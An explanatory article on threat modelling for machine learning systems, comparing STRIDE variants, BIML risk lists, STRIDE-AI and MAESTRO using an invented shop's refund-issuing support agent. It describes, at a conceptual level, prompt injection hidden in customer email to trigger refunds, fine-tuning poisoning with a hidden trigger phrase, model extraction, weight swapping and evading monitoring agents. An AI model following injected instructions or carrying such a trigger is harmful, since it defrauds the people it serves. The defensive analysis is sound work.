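# Threat modelling for machine learning systems: organising risks by attacker goal or by system component

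## What a threat model is, and the example system

A threat model is a structured account of a system, what could go wrong with it, and how the people responsible for it respond. *TRACE* (Beyer, 2026) describes threat modelling as working out what a system must protect, which people or programs can influence it, and how it might break down, before a real failure occurs. The work is most useful early, while design decisions are still easy to change. According to a Tufts University page, the finished document includes the potential threats, an action against each one, and a way to check both the model and whether the actions succeeded.

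Threat modelling is an older engineering practice, and machine learning adds new risks for it to cover. A machine learning system's behaviour comes partly from data rather than code, so someone who can alter the data may be able to alter the behaviour. A language model that reads email may also act on text that a stranger put in a message.

An analyst can sort the resulting list of threats by component (a part of the system shown on a diagram), asset (something of value), attacker goal (the outcome an attacker wants) or entry point (where outside data comes in). Each arrangement groups different threats together and makes some easier to think of than others. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a joint statement by fifteen practitioners, advises representing a system in several ways, because no single view is ideal and a second one may reveal different problems.

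### Threats, sources and boundaries

An online shop has an automated support agent that can issue refunds. One threat is that a customer could write an email that persuades the agent to issue a refund the shop does not owe. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the American standards institute NIST, defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, its assets or other people through an information system, whether by unauthorised access, by destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or by denial of service.

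People use the word *threat* more loosely than this. The entry for it in NIST's online glossary collects some twenty definitions from the institute's own publications. Most are near copies of one another, but one equates a threat with the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* says that some security specialists use the word for the person behind an attack.

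"Threat source" is the clearer name for whoever or whatever causes a threat. NIST's handbook lists four types: hostile attacks, human errors, structural failures of equipment or software that the organisation controls, and disasters or failures beyond its control. Different sources can cause the same event. In the handbook's example, a server could go offline because of a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. An analyst who considers only attackers would miss the last three causes.

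A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit. In the shop, for example, there might be no check on a refund before the agent issues it. NIST looks for vulnerabilities in procedures, governance and supplier relationships as well as in software. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) describes one that is particular to machine learning, which is that models are inherently open to systematic manipulation of their inputs. This stems from limits of the learning algorithm, so there may be no faulty line of code to correct.

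An asset is something of value that needs protection, such as money, customer records or the model itself. Bitton and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the data, components, processes and services of a machine learning pipeline, and most of the fifteen assets they list are components. It helps to distinguish assets from components, because an asset such as customer records may be stored in three components, while the shop's reputation is not stored in any.

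The last two terms refer to parts of the diagram. A trust boundary is a line across which data or requests pass between parties with different privileges. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* calls it a logical construct, so it need not coincide with a firewall or a building. An entry point is a place where data from outside a trust boundary enters the system. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, has analysts identify entry points to see where an attacker could interact with an application. People who mean no harm also send data through these points, and their data can cause trouble too.

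### The four questions

Much current practice follows four questions that Adam Shostack, who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, gives them in this form:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

He asks people not to reword them. "What are we building?", for instance, would bring in the whole system, including finished parts that are hard to change, whereas "working on" keeps attention on the part that is changing anyway. The usual answer is a data flow diagram, which shows external entities, processes, data stores and the flows between them, though Shostack accepts any sketch that works. For machine learning, the diagram has to cover earlier stages than usual. In its early guidance, Microsoft told reviewers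 to ask whether a model learns from data that users supply. *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), a commentary on that guidance from the Shostack + Friends Blog, suggests that this amounts to asking whether the team drew a diagram that includes the training data.

The second question avoids the word "threat" on purpose, because technical staff can get caught up arguing about what counts as one. Analysts often use a prompt list to answer it, such as STRIDE, which names six categories of threat. The third question allows for more than repairs. The shop could mitigate the refund threat by capping automatic refunds, eliminate it by taking refunds away from the agent, transfer it to an insurer, or accept it and budget for the loss. Shostack regards the repairs as ordinary engineering work, and thinks that counting them as part of threat modelling makes it look like more work than it is.

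The fourth question was originally a mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, had found threats and had filed tickets. It now covers whether the work was effective and efficient. The Threat Modeling Manifesto asks instead whether the team did a "good enough" job. Shostack, who co-wrote the manifesto, thinks that wording is useful for beginners but takes attention away from the long term, where a team can watch for less rework and for fewer or milder findings from penetration tests and incident reports. Neither wording gives a team a measure it could apply on the day it finishes.

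### Two meanings of "threat model"

Papers on attacks against machine learning also have a "threat model" section, but its scope is much narrower. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a threat model as typically a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey of inputs that fool image classifiers, also calls it an "attacker model".

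The assumptions make claims about a defence testable. If a researcher claims that a defence works but sets no limits on the attacker, often either no experiment could refute the claim or any experiment would. For example, every classifier fails if the attacker may replace the whole image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore treats the threat model as part of the defence. Attack results also need a threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, argues that success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across different ones. A high success rate for a backdoor planted during training measures a different risk from a high success rate for a sticker that confuses a camera.

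*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) separates an attacker's knowledge, which is what they can see or know about, such as the training data or the model's parameters, from their capability, which is what they can alter. The paper notes that research papers often treat each item as present or absent, while real systems may have several levels of access. Bitton and colleagues list eleven kinds of access, from controlling the whole pipeline to sending queries and seeing only the final decision.

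The narrower meaning can be called attacker assumptions, and these belong inside the engineering document. For the shop's refund threat, the document must state that the attacker can send email, cannot read the database and does not know the agent's instructions. Attacker assumptions cannot replace the document, for two reasons. First, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* concedes that they describe a hypothetical attacker who may have no bearing on real-world attackers, whereas the engineering document has to cover who is likely to attack. Second, plenty can go wrong without an attacker, and attacker assumptions do not cover those failures.

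### How the models work and how people attack them

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters, also called weights, to fit data. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, such as a shop's old support conversations. Inference means running a trained model on new input.

In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents before inference and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. An agent is a language model that plans and acts through tools such as email, databases or a command line. The model only produces text, and a surrounding program reads that text and carries out any action requested in it.

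Poisoning, one of three recurring kinds of attack, means altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes the basic case, in which an adversary inserts malicious samples into the training set. In a subtler version, the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in data that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), which presents a threat modelling method for agents, compares it to code injection in ordinary software, since the injected text acts with whatever powers the agent has. According to the paper, current defences lower the chance that an injection succeeds but cannot eliminate it.

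Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. It leaves the original unchanged, so it counts as an attack on confidentiality.

### The example system: a shop's support agent

The example is an invented online shop that uses an agent to answer its support email. Three external entities deal with the system. Customers email it, a freelance author writes the shop's help articles, and a supplier provides the base language model.

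Inside, the shop runs four processes:

- The mail gateway receives and sends email.
- The agent program assembles the model's input and carries out the actions that the model requests.
- The model server runs inference.
- The fine-tuning job trains the model further on past conversations, once a month.

It also has four data stores. The article index holds the help articles in searchable form, the order database holds orders and refunds, the ticket archive holds old conversations, and the model registry holds the weights of every version of the model. Seventeen one-way flows connect these eleven parts.

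| No. | From | To | What the flow carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer | Mail gateway | Emails and attachments |
| 2 | Mail gateway | Customer | Replies |
| 3 | Mail gateway | Agent program | The content of each email |
| 4 | Agent program | Mail gateway | Replies to send |
| 5 | Agent program | Article index | Search queries |
| 6 | Article index | Agent program | Matching passages |
| 7 | Agent program | Model server | The model's input: instructions, email, passages, order details |
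| 8 | Model server | Agent program | The model's output: a reply or a request for an action |
| 9 | Agent program | Order database | Look-ups and refunds |
| 10 | Order database | Agent program | Order records and confirmations |
| 11 | Mail gateway | Ticket archive | Copies of emails and replies |
| 12 | Ticket archive | Fine-tuning job | Past conversations, as training data |
| 13 | Fine-tuning job | Model registry | New weights |
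| 14 | Model registry | Fine-tuning job | Current weights, as the starting point |
| 15 | Model registry | Model server | The weights to run |
| 16 | Model supplier | Model registry | The original weights |
| 17 | Help-article author | Article index | New and revised articles |

Suppose a customer emails to say that a parcel arrived broken. The gateway passes the email to the agent program, which fetches the customer's order and the article on damaged goods, then sends all three to the model server as one piece of text. The model outputs a request to refund the order. The program writes the refund into the order database, gets a polite reply from the model and passes the reply to the gateway. The gateway sends the reply and files a copy of the exchange in the ticket archive. The fine-tuning job reads that copy the next month.

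One trust boundary runs around the shop's own processes and stores. Four flows cross it, and three of them bring data in through the system's entry points: the customer's email, the supplier's weights and the author's articles. A more detailed diagram would add the shop's staff and boundaries inside the shop, such as one between the agent program and the order database. Microsoft asks for only enough detail in a data flow diagram to understand the system's security properties and where it is open to attack.

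### Five reference threats

Five threats to this system serve as a fixed test for any layout:

1. Hidden instructions in a customer's email cause a refund.
2. Planted tickets enter fine-tuning and teach the model a hidden trigger.
3. A competitor copies the model through ordinary queries.
4. Someone swaps the weights in the registry.
5. With no attacker, the agent wrongly refunds many orders.

The email refund is an example of prompt injection. The model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's words in the same input, and treats a sentence from the customer as an order from the shop. Van hamme and colleagues analyse a similar attack, in which a malicious customer of a booking platform hides instructions in an email attachment, as HTML comments or invisible characters, to obtain other customers' records. They rate the likelihood of the injection step as high even after they add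 controls elsewhere, because the agent's job is to read customer email. The rating is expert judgement on a three-step scale, not a measured success rate.

The attack through planted tickets takes longer. An attacker sends emails containing an odd phrase and uses argument or prompt injection to get generous answers from the agent. The archive keeps both sides of each exchange, and the fine-tuning job may then train the model to associate the phrase with generous answers. Months later, when the original tickets look like old, closed cases, an email containing the phrase triggers the behaviour.

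The competitor in the third threat also writes as a customer. It sends thousands of reasonable questions and trains its own model on the answers. No single email is suspicious, and the shop would not notice anything missing.

An attacker needs write access to the registry to swap the weights. The model server loads whatever file it finds there. The diagram shows only the supplier and the fine-tuning job writing to the registry, but it leaves out staff, and a staff member with the right password could also do so.

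In the fifth threat, the agent misreads a badly worded help article, or simply makes a mistake, and refunds several hundred orders before anyone notices. Van hamme and colleagues describe how a similar accident could happen in their own case. The model writes a database command without the condition limiting it to one record, so a routine request from the developer corrupts booking records and triggers erroneous refunds. They conclude that analysts should assess accidents as rigorously as attacks once a system acts on its own.

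It is debatable whether the fifth belongs in a threat model. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, separates security, which protects a system from its environment, from safety, which protects the environment from the system. On this view, threat modelling belongs to security, and safety engineering may have better methods for harms that the system itself causes. NIST's definitions support including it, since they count human error and software failure as threat sources. The shop needs to cover mass refunds somewhere, and its second question, what can go wrong, includes them. Khlaaf's distinction is still useful in practice, because an analyst who searches a system for intruders may miss harm that doesn't involve one.

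The first and fifth threats are easy to miss because the agent program has permission to issue refunds and every permission check passes. Beyer argues that most established methods assume a system behaves correctly if nobody exceeds their rights, so they offer little guidance on actors who use their rights to do harm. He mainly means administrators and other privileged people, but he also includes automation.

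### One threat, three places in the file

The first threat's place in the document depends on the layout. In a layout sorted by component, it goes under the agent program, which writes the refund into the order database. An analyst could equally put it under the model server, since the model's output contained the request. Either way, the entry goes to engineers who can change the software. Under the agent program, it is next to the fifth threat, mass refunds, which a limit on refunds per hour would also reduce.

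Sorting by attacker goal puts the same threat under taking money from the shop, alongside frauds that involve no machine learning, such as a false claim that a parcel never came. Whoever handles fraud is the reader best able to judge this threat.

An analyst who sorts by entry point lists this threat under the customer's email at the mail gateway. The planted tickets and the competitor's queries come in by the same route, so the analyst puts all three threats on one page, although they had seemed to concern the order database, the fine-tuning job and the model server.

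## Listing threats component by component with STRIDE

Analysts who sort threats by component usually use STRIDE, a list of six threat categories that they apply to each part of a data flow diagram. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) introduced it in *The threats to our products*, published in an internal Microsoft journal, to help product teams find threats during design. The paper stayed inside the company for more than a decade, according to Dark Reading's *20 Years of STRIDE*. In that article, Shostack credits Kohnfelder and Garg with being the first to structure the search for threats. He compares their paper with one on smart cards that he and Bruce Schneier wrote at around the same time, in which two experts reported the threats they had thought of. Jawad, Jaskolka and colleagues (2025), in *STRIDESEA*, call STRIDE the most widely used way to classify threats in practice.

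Each category corresponds to a security property that an attacker would violate. The pairs below come from *Threat Modeling* by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, and the examples come from the shop.

| Category | Property violated | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone writes to the shop as another customer |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone edits a record in the order database |
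| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies having cancelled an order |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider reads the ticket archive |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of email stops the agent from answering |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A customer manages to run commands on the shop's server |

The STRIDE categories overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* warns that the classification is not rigorous, since someone who elevates their privileges may then tamper with data. Hernan and colleagues tell readers not to worry too much about the labels. A label is useful mainly because it suggests a type of response, such as encryption for information disclosure.

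### From the diagram to a response

At first, Microsoft's teams met to look at each piece of a diagram and ask what the spoofing or tampering threat against it might be. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* calls this ad hoc. Shostack (2007), in *STRIDE chart*, reported that brainstorming worked a lot better with some structure. Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard provided that structure by analysing records of past vulnerabilities. Their analysis remained unpublished, but Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, explains that each type of element on a diagram tends to attract particular categories of threat. Microsoft named the resulting method STRIDE-per-element.

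The analyst starts by drawing the diagram, and Hernan and colleagues offer some rules for checking it. Every data store needs someone who writes to it or reads from it, and a process must always do the writing and reading, because data can't go directly from a person to a disk. The shop's diagram breaks the second rule twice, by sending the supplier's weights straight into the model registry (flow 16) and the author's articles straight into the article index (flow 17). In reality some program receives each of them, and the shop could use that program to check a signature or hold an article for review. The diagram will do for a first pass, but the analyst should add both programs before relying on it.

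The next step is to mark the trust boundaries. Hernan and colleagues treat everything on the far side of a boundary as an external entity, because an attacker doesn't have to use the software the designers expected. A flow that crosses a boundary deserves more attention than a flow inside it. The inner flow still deserves some, because the designers may have put the boundary in the wrong place or may later move a component.

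The analyst then goes through each element and applies the categories that fit its type. Microsoft explains that elevation of privilege does not apply to a data store, which only holds data and has no privileges of its own. It adds that an external entity could be a person, whom an attacker can impersonate and who can deny having done something, but that the other four categories make little sense for a person. All six categories apply to processes.

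| Element type | Categories that apply | Number in the shop | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | 3 | 6 |
| Process | All six | 4 | 24 |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 4 | 12 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 17 | 51 |
| Total | | 28 | 93 |

The analyst uses each pairing of an element with a category as a prompt to look for threats. "Model registry, tampering" becomes a threat when the analyst writes down who does what, and with what effect. For example, a staff member with the registry password replaces the weights, and the model server loads them. A pairing may yield several threats or none.

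Finally, the team decides how to respond. Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) tells the team to choose a mitigation for each threat it cares about, and to continue until it has dealt with every category for every element. Shostack lists four responses in order of preference: redesign the system, use a standard mitigation such as access control, invent a mitigation (with caution), and accept the risk.

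Choosing a defence can take some thought. In *A Follow-on Conversation About Threat Modeling* (Howard, 2009), a developer wants to protect stored files with a list of permitted users, one of which is the server program. Her colleague objects that an attacker who takes over the server program would have its identity, and so its access to the files. They settle on encrypting the files before they reach the server. The same objection applies to the shop's order database, where a rule that only the agent program may write refunds gives no protection against someone who can steer that program.

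### Visiting interactions instead of elements

In a second variant, STRIDE-per-interaction, the analyst examines each exchange between two elements. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), which compares the two variants, defines an interaction as an origin, a destination and whatever passes between them. It also notes that STRIDE-per-interaction has its own chart, which limits the threat categories to consider for each kind of interaction.

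In flow 9, for example, the agent program sends a refund to the order database. With STRIDE-per-element, the analyst considers the program, the flow and the database separately. With STRIDE-per-interaction, they consider all three together, and can ask whether the database would detect a refund that came from another program.

The argument for the interaction variant is that threats arise from how parts of a system interact. Christl and Tarrach (2021), in *The analysis approach of ThreatGet*, quote Shostack's line from his 2014 book that "threats don't show up in a vacuum". However, the analyst has more to keep in mind at each step. In the same book, Shostack recommends the element variant to beginners and calls the interaction variant too complex to use without the chart at hand.

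### Ninety-three prompts, and the complaint about volume

The shop's total depends on whether repudiation applies to data stores, and sources disagree about this cell of the element chart. Hernan and colleagues do not apply it to data stores. Shostack applies it to stores that are logs, because someone who deletes a log can then deny what it recorded. If the shop uses its ticket archive to settle disputes, the archive counts as a log and the total rises to 94. Microsoft's explanation of the chart lists repudiation for data stores in general, and *Final Architecture Specification of security, privacy, and incentive mechanisms* (2009) does the same in its chart. If repudiation applies to every data store, the shop has 97 prompts.

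How the analyst draws the diagram affects the total more. Adding the two missing programs that receive weights and articles gives the diagram two more processes and two more flows, which raises the total from 93 to 111. Two competent analysts could therefore get quite different totals for the same shop, and neither total would measure how much danger it is in.

Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* describes a threat model of Husky AI, its author's small image classifier from 2020 that recognises huskies. Microsoft's threat modelling tool generated 96 threats from a diagram of the system. That is close to the earlier figure of 93, but probably by coincidence, because the tool seems to count differently. Rains announced in *New Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool 2014 Now Available* that the tool had switched from analysing elements to analysing interactions, although Microsoft's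 *Threat Modeling Tool* documentation still lists "STRIDE per Element" as a feature.

Husky AI's author found the threats repetitive and reports that engineers commonly complain about the tool's noise and the time a review takes. The published write-up describes nineteen threats, nine of which the author chose to try as attacks. *A Study on the Security Requirements Analysis* (2024) applied STRIDE-per-element to a system for remote work and arrived at 402 threats. According to Shostack, a typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements. At the shop's average of a little over three prompts per element, 150 elements would give about 500 prompts. A team spending two minutes on each would need more than sixteen hours.

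The lists get long because the chart applies multiple categories to each element, whether or not the resulting prompts matter. It already leaves out many of the 168 prompts that all six categories would produce for the shop's 28 elements. Even so, Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 threats for a tiny diagram and concedes that many or most of them mean little. For instance, nobody gains by impersonating a caller of a program that accepts requests from anyone. STRIDE also doesn't rank threats, as Beyer points out, so a trivial prompt looks just like a serious one. Hernan and colleagues recommend shortening the list by merging similar elements inside the same boundary.

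The volume is defensible because the method has to work for people who are not security experts. Shostack assumed that most of Microsoft's practitioners had received at most two hours of training in threat modelling over the previous few years. Many of them got nothing from the advice to "think like an attacker". With a chart, they can see what to consider next, and a reviewer can check that they considered everything on it. This works for a machine learning system only if the chart's prompts lead people to the threats that a model introduces.

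### What the prompts find in the shop

The swapped weights are easy to find because one of the 93 prompts, "Model registry, tampering", almost states the threat. The Husky AI threat model also includes it, and considers signing the model files and storing their hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file changes. The same entry covers repudiation, since whoever replaced the model might deny it and it was unclear whether the system logged access. The shop's analyst could miss the repudiation threat, because the diagram leaves out the staff and the chart gives the registry no repudiation prompt, as it is not a log. Drawing staff as an external entity would fix that, but would add two prompts, plus those for any new flows.

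The email refund is harder. Tampering does not apply to the customer's email (flow 1), because the email arrives exactly as its sender wrote it. Spoofing does not apply either if the sender is a real customer. The best match is elevation of privilege on the agent program. Kohnfelder and Garg include in that category the running of untrusted data as code inside a trusted process, and hidden instructions do much the same in plain English. An analyst will notice the resemblance only if they know that a language model may obey text in its input. Otherwise, they will look for missing permission checks and inputs that overflow the program's memory, then move on.

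The attacker plants tickets only by sending email, which the mail gateway files in the archive as designed. The relevant prompt, "ticket archive, tampering", suggests an intruder who breaks into the archive. To spot the threat, the analyst has to know that the shop's agent is fine-tuned on whatever the archive contains, including customers' emails, so anyone with an email address can influence the model. Husky AI's author knew of this kind of threat and listed mislabelled uploads for completeness, but marked them as not applicable because Husky AI does not learn from users' images.

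Copying the model is a form of information disclosure, a category the chart offers for both the registry and the replies to customers. An analyst will think of someone downloading the weights from the registry, or intercepting replies meant for another person. The competitor does neither, since it is the intended recipient of every reply it collects. Only an analyst who knows that a large number of outputs can reveal a model will write this threat down. Embrace The Red lists someone gaining read access to the model file, but not someone copying the model through queries. This is only weak evidence of a blind spot, because the author would have published the weights anyway if the file had been small enough to upload.

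The mass refunds don't clearly fit any STRIDE category, because nobody has impersonated anyone or exceeded their permissions. An analyst who already had the accident in mind could file it under tampering. Kohnfelder and Garg's original paper defines a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect, and its examples of tampering include data corrupted by faulty code. Hernan and colleagues define integrity as data changing only in appropriate ways, which excludes several hundred mistaken refunds. But the word "tampering" makes people look for a culprit, and none of the prompts covers harm that a program could cause while doing its permitted job.

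### Shostack on Microsoft's machine learning guidance

A perturbation attack alters a model's input, often slightly, so that the model gives a wrong answer. Microsoft's early guidance on machine learning listed it as one of eleven attacks, alongside six kinds of failure. Shostack, commenting on that guidance in the Shostack + Friends Blog, wrote that he would not generally expect a STRIDE analysis to discover perturbation attacks unless the analysts had special training. Husky AI's author knew about these attacks but struggled to classify them, calling them spoofing in the main text and tampering in the appendix.

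Shostack still thought a diagram would help. In Microsoft's example, someone adds noise to an X-ray image so that the model's prediction changes from normal to abnormal, and Microsoft claimed that the attacker needs no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and disagreed. An attacker might obtain and alter a copy of the image, but to affect the patient's result they would have to put it back in the hospital's image store, which requires write access. He concluded that the attack involves at least one traditional kind of misuse, tampering. The categories might not have led anyone to this attack, but the diagram shows where it happens and what access it requires.

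The shop's diagram also helps locate the attack. The row for flow 7 shows that a stranger's words reach the model together with the shop's own. But the shop has no permission to tighten, as the hospital does when it restricts who writes to its image store, because the shop invites email from everyone.

Shostack also objected that the guidance had very little on bias, and that three of its eight review questions on harm to customers were about trolling or bad publicity. He worried that so many review questions would make threat modelling look like something a security adviser does just before launch. He suggested rewording them for teams that are still designing, for example by asking how they will know if someone poisons their data. He left open whether analysts should fit the new attacks into STRIDE or draw up a new list, and others have since written versions of STRIDE for AI.

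### Why one attack ends up on several rows

STRIDE-per-element records one element and one category at a time, although Kohnfelder and Garg knew that a sophisticated attack can have several steps, with one minor break-in leading to another. Hernan and colleagues advise analysts not to get too caught up in tracking the consequences of each threat. *Threat Trees* (Shostack, 2014), which breaks each prompt down into more specific attacks, also keeps to "first-order threats". Someone who has full control of a machine can tamper with many files on it, and an analyst who wrote out every such consequence would repeat much of the document on every row.

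The planted tickets show what gets lost. The attack would occupy at least four rows:

- Agent program, elevation of privilege: the attacker gets generous answers out of the agent.
- Ticket archive, tampering: the gateway files those answers with the odd phrase.
- Model registry, tampering: the fine-tuning job saves weights that contain the trigger.
- Order database, tampering: months later, an email with the phrase causes a refund.

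Different engineers may be responsible for these rows, and each row can look minor on its own. A generous answer costs the shop one refund, and an odd ticket in an archive costs it nothing. If the team accepts the risk in each row separately, it accepts the risk of the whole attack without discussing it.

Hernan and colleagues admit that even if every component resists spoofing, nobody can yet show that the system they form does too. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) cites a study of power-grid monitoring equipment that similarly concluded that STRIDE was light and effective for single components but could miss threats that arise only between them. Examining each interaction helps find threats between two neighbouring elements, but the planted tickets involve at least ten of the shop's seventeen flows.

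Software could connect the rows. Christl and Tarrach wrote in 2021 that their analysis tool, ThreatGet, could not yet fully link one threat to the next. They planned to record what each threat requires and what it makes possible, so that the tool could assemble threats into a path. A team can do a simple version by hand, by numbering the rows and noting which earlier row enables each one. Jawad and colleagues first list threats with STRIDE, then build attack trees, which show how separate threats combine into a complete attack.

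## Component and asset lists made for machine learning

Plain STRIDE depends on what the analyst already knows about attacks on machine learning. Since 2020, several groups have published lists where a security engineer can look up what tends to go wrong with a dataset, a model or an agent. The lists differ in what they attach threats to and how much work they leave to the analyst.

### A generic pipeline and its 78 risks

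*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a security research group, divides a generic machine learning system into nine components and lists 78 risks to it. The components follow the flow of data: raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm and outputs. An analyst maps their own system onto these components and reads the risks under each. The paper shows this mapping for Google's translation system, where the raw data includes Wikipedia articles and the outputs are sentences in another language.

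The mapping helps the shop find two gaps before anyone reads the risks. The ticket archive is a dataset and the fine-tuning job runs the learning algorithm, but nothing in the diagram corresponds to dataset assembly or evaluation. The shop trains on whatever the archive contains and runs the new weights on the model server without testing them. An analyst using STRIDE-per-element could easily miss both gaps, because the method examines only the elements in the diagram.

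From the 78 risks, McGraw and colleagues chose a top ten that mixes attacks with "intrinsic design flaws", meaning mistakes by well-intentioned engineers. Adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model give a wrong answer) come first and data poisoning second. The list also includes overfitting, where a model memorises its training data and performs badly on new data, and results that nobody can reproduce. The third risk, manipulation of a system that keeps learning while in use, is similar to the planted tickets, although the shop retrains monthly rather than continuously. For poisoning, McGraw and colleagues advise engineers to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker can control, which in the shop depends mainly on how many emails the attacker is willing to send.

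The longer list's entry on "looping" fits the shop even better. Looping happens when a model's output later becomes its own input. The entry includes a rumour that Google Translate once trained on pages it had translated itself. The shop does something similar, because the archive keeps the agent's replies. If the agent misreads the refund policy in March, its mistaken replies become training data in April, even without an attacker.

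McGraw and colleagues call their list "somewhat dauntingly large". Shostack reviewed it in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog and found that the entries overlap. For example, he could not tell which problems belong under "data confidentiality" and which under "storage", since poor storage is one way to lose confidentiality. The entries also mix things an attacker could do, things that could go wrong, and consequences such as legal trouble. He expected the analysis to take longer than a STRIDE session and thought the list was more like a library than a prompt. He thought someone could build the analysis into a tool, and that people could test how well it works for its intended readers.

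The institute (BIML) published an edition for large language models in January 2024, with 81 risks, which it presents as an adaptation of the original 78. According to the summary in jmason.ie's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024), it still sorts risks by component, and adds entries for the system as a whole and for "black box" foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that their users cannot inspect. McGraw counts 23 black-box risks and thinks regulation is needed to address them. The shop cannot inspect its supplier's base model. It can decide how to use the model, but it has no say in how the supplier collected the training data.

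### Starting from how an asset fails

Mauri and Damiani's *STRIDE-AI* (2021) proposed a method that starts from assets. This first version deals mostly with data. Their *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022) added tables for models and for artefacts such as a model's architecture and hardware design. A different framework published in 2026 is also called STRIDE-AI, but here the name always refers to Mauri and Damiani's method.

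They borrow failure mode and effects analysis, a procedure that began in the military and spread to aerospace and other industries. The people responsible for an asset list its functions and note which depend on other assets. They then look for defects that could stop a function from working, using questions such as "What must the asset not do?" After that, a security analyst maps each failure to a STRIDE category.

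The order matters for the mass refunds. The deployed model's function is to request refunds that the shop owes, so an obvious failure is requesting refunds the shop does not owe. The team can write this down without imagining who would cause it. Mauri and Damiani's entry for deployed models includes failing to perform the task at the desired level of accuracy.

To connect failures to STRIDE, they redefine its six security properties for machine learning:

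| STRIDE category | Property | Definition for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | The model verifiably generated the output |
| Tampering | Integrity | Unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to information used or generated in the model's life cycle |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model generated its output |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Running the model exposes nothing except its input and output |
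| Denial of service | Availability | The model computes useful outputs, clearly distinguishable from random noise |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive the outputs |

Two of these definitions are broader than the usual ones. A model that answers promptly with nonsense counts as unavailable, and adding data counts as a breach of integrity even if the existing data stays the same. The integrity definition therefore covers poisoning, but only if the addition is "unauthorised". Every customer is allowed to email the shop, so an analyst who reads the definition strictly could still decide that planted tickets do not violate integrity.

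Confidentiality has a more exact definition for training data. Suppose the shop trains a model F on a set of tickets f, then replaces one ticket e with a random ticket r and trains a second model F′ on f − {e} + {r}. The training set is confidential if someone who observes F can infer the same information about e as someone who observes F′. Studying the model should not reveal what a particular customer's ticket contained or whether it was in the training set.

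Mauri and Damiani try the method on a solar energy company. Devices at its power stations record and sign sensor readings, the company labels them, and a separate platform trains a model on the labelled data to predict equipment failures. An attacker could tamper with the training data by inserting false readings or changing labels. The signatures let the analyst rule out false readings but don't protect the labels, which the company adds after the devices have signed. A signature from the shop's mail gateway would have a similar limit, because it would prove that a ticket came through the gateway, and the planted tickets come through it too.

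Once the failures are written down, much of the remaining work is looking up rows in a table, and this step is less reliable. The general table lists four properties for raw data but omits integrity, although the solar example assigns integrity to every raw data asset. For labelled data, the table lists authenticity and integrity but not confidentiality, even though confidentiality is carefully defined for training sets. An analyst who looked up the ticket archive under either heading could therefore miss a threat, and would do better to consider all six properties for each important asset.

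### Layers, and an extra letter, for agents

These lists mostly treat a model as something that makes predictions, but an agent also takes actions. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) argues that older methods struggle with agents' unpredictability and with groups of agents that collude or compete. His framework, MAESTRO, divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats to each.

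| Layer | What it adds to the analysis | Example threat | Counterpart in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying model | Copying the model through queries | The supplier's weights |
| 2. Data operations | Data stores and retrieval | Poisoning training data | Ticket archive, article index |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software for building agents | Malicious code in a library | Agent program |
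| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The machines that run the agent | Malicious code in a software package | Not on the diagram |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | Feeding false data to monitoring tools | Not on the diagram |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls across all layers, including agents that do security work | Evading a security agent | Not on the diagram |
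| 7. Agent ecosystem | The agent's dealings with users, applications and other agents | Manipulating an agent into misusing its tools | Customer email, refunds |

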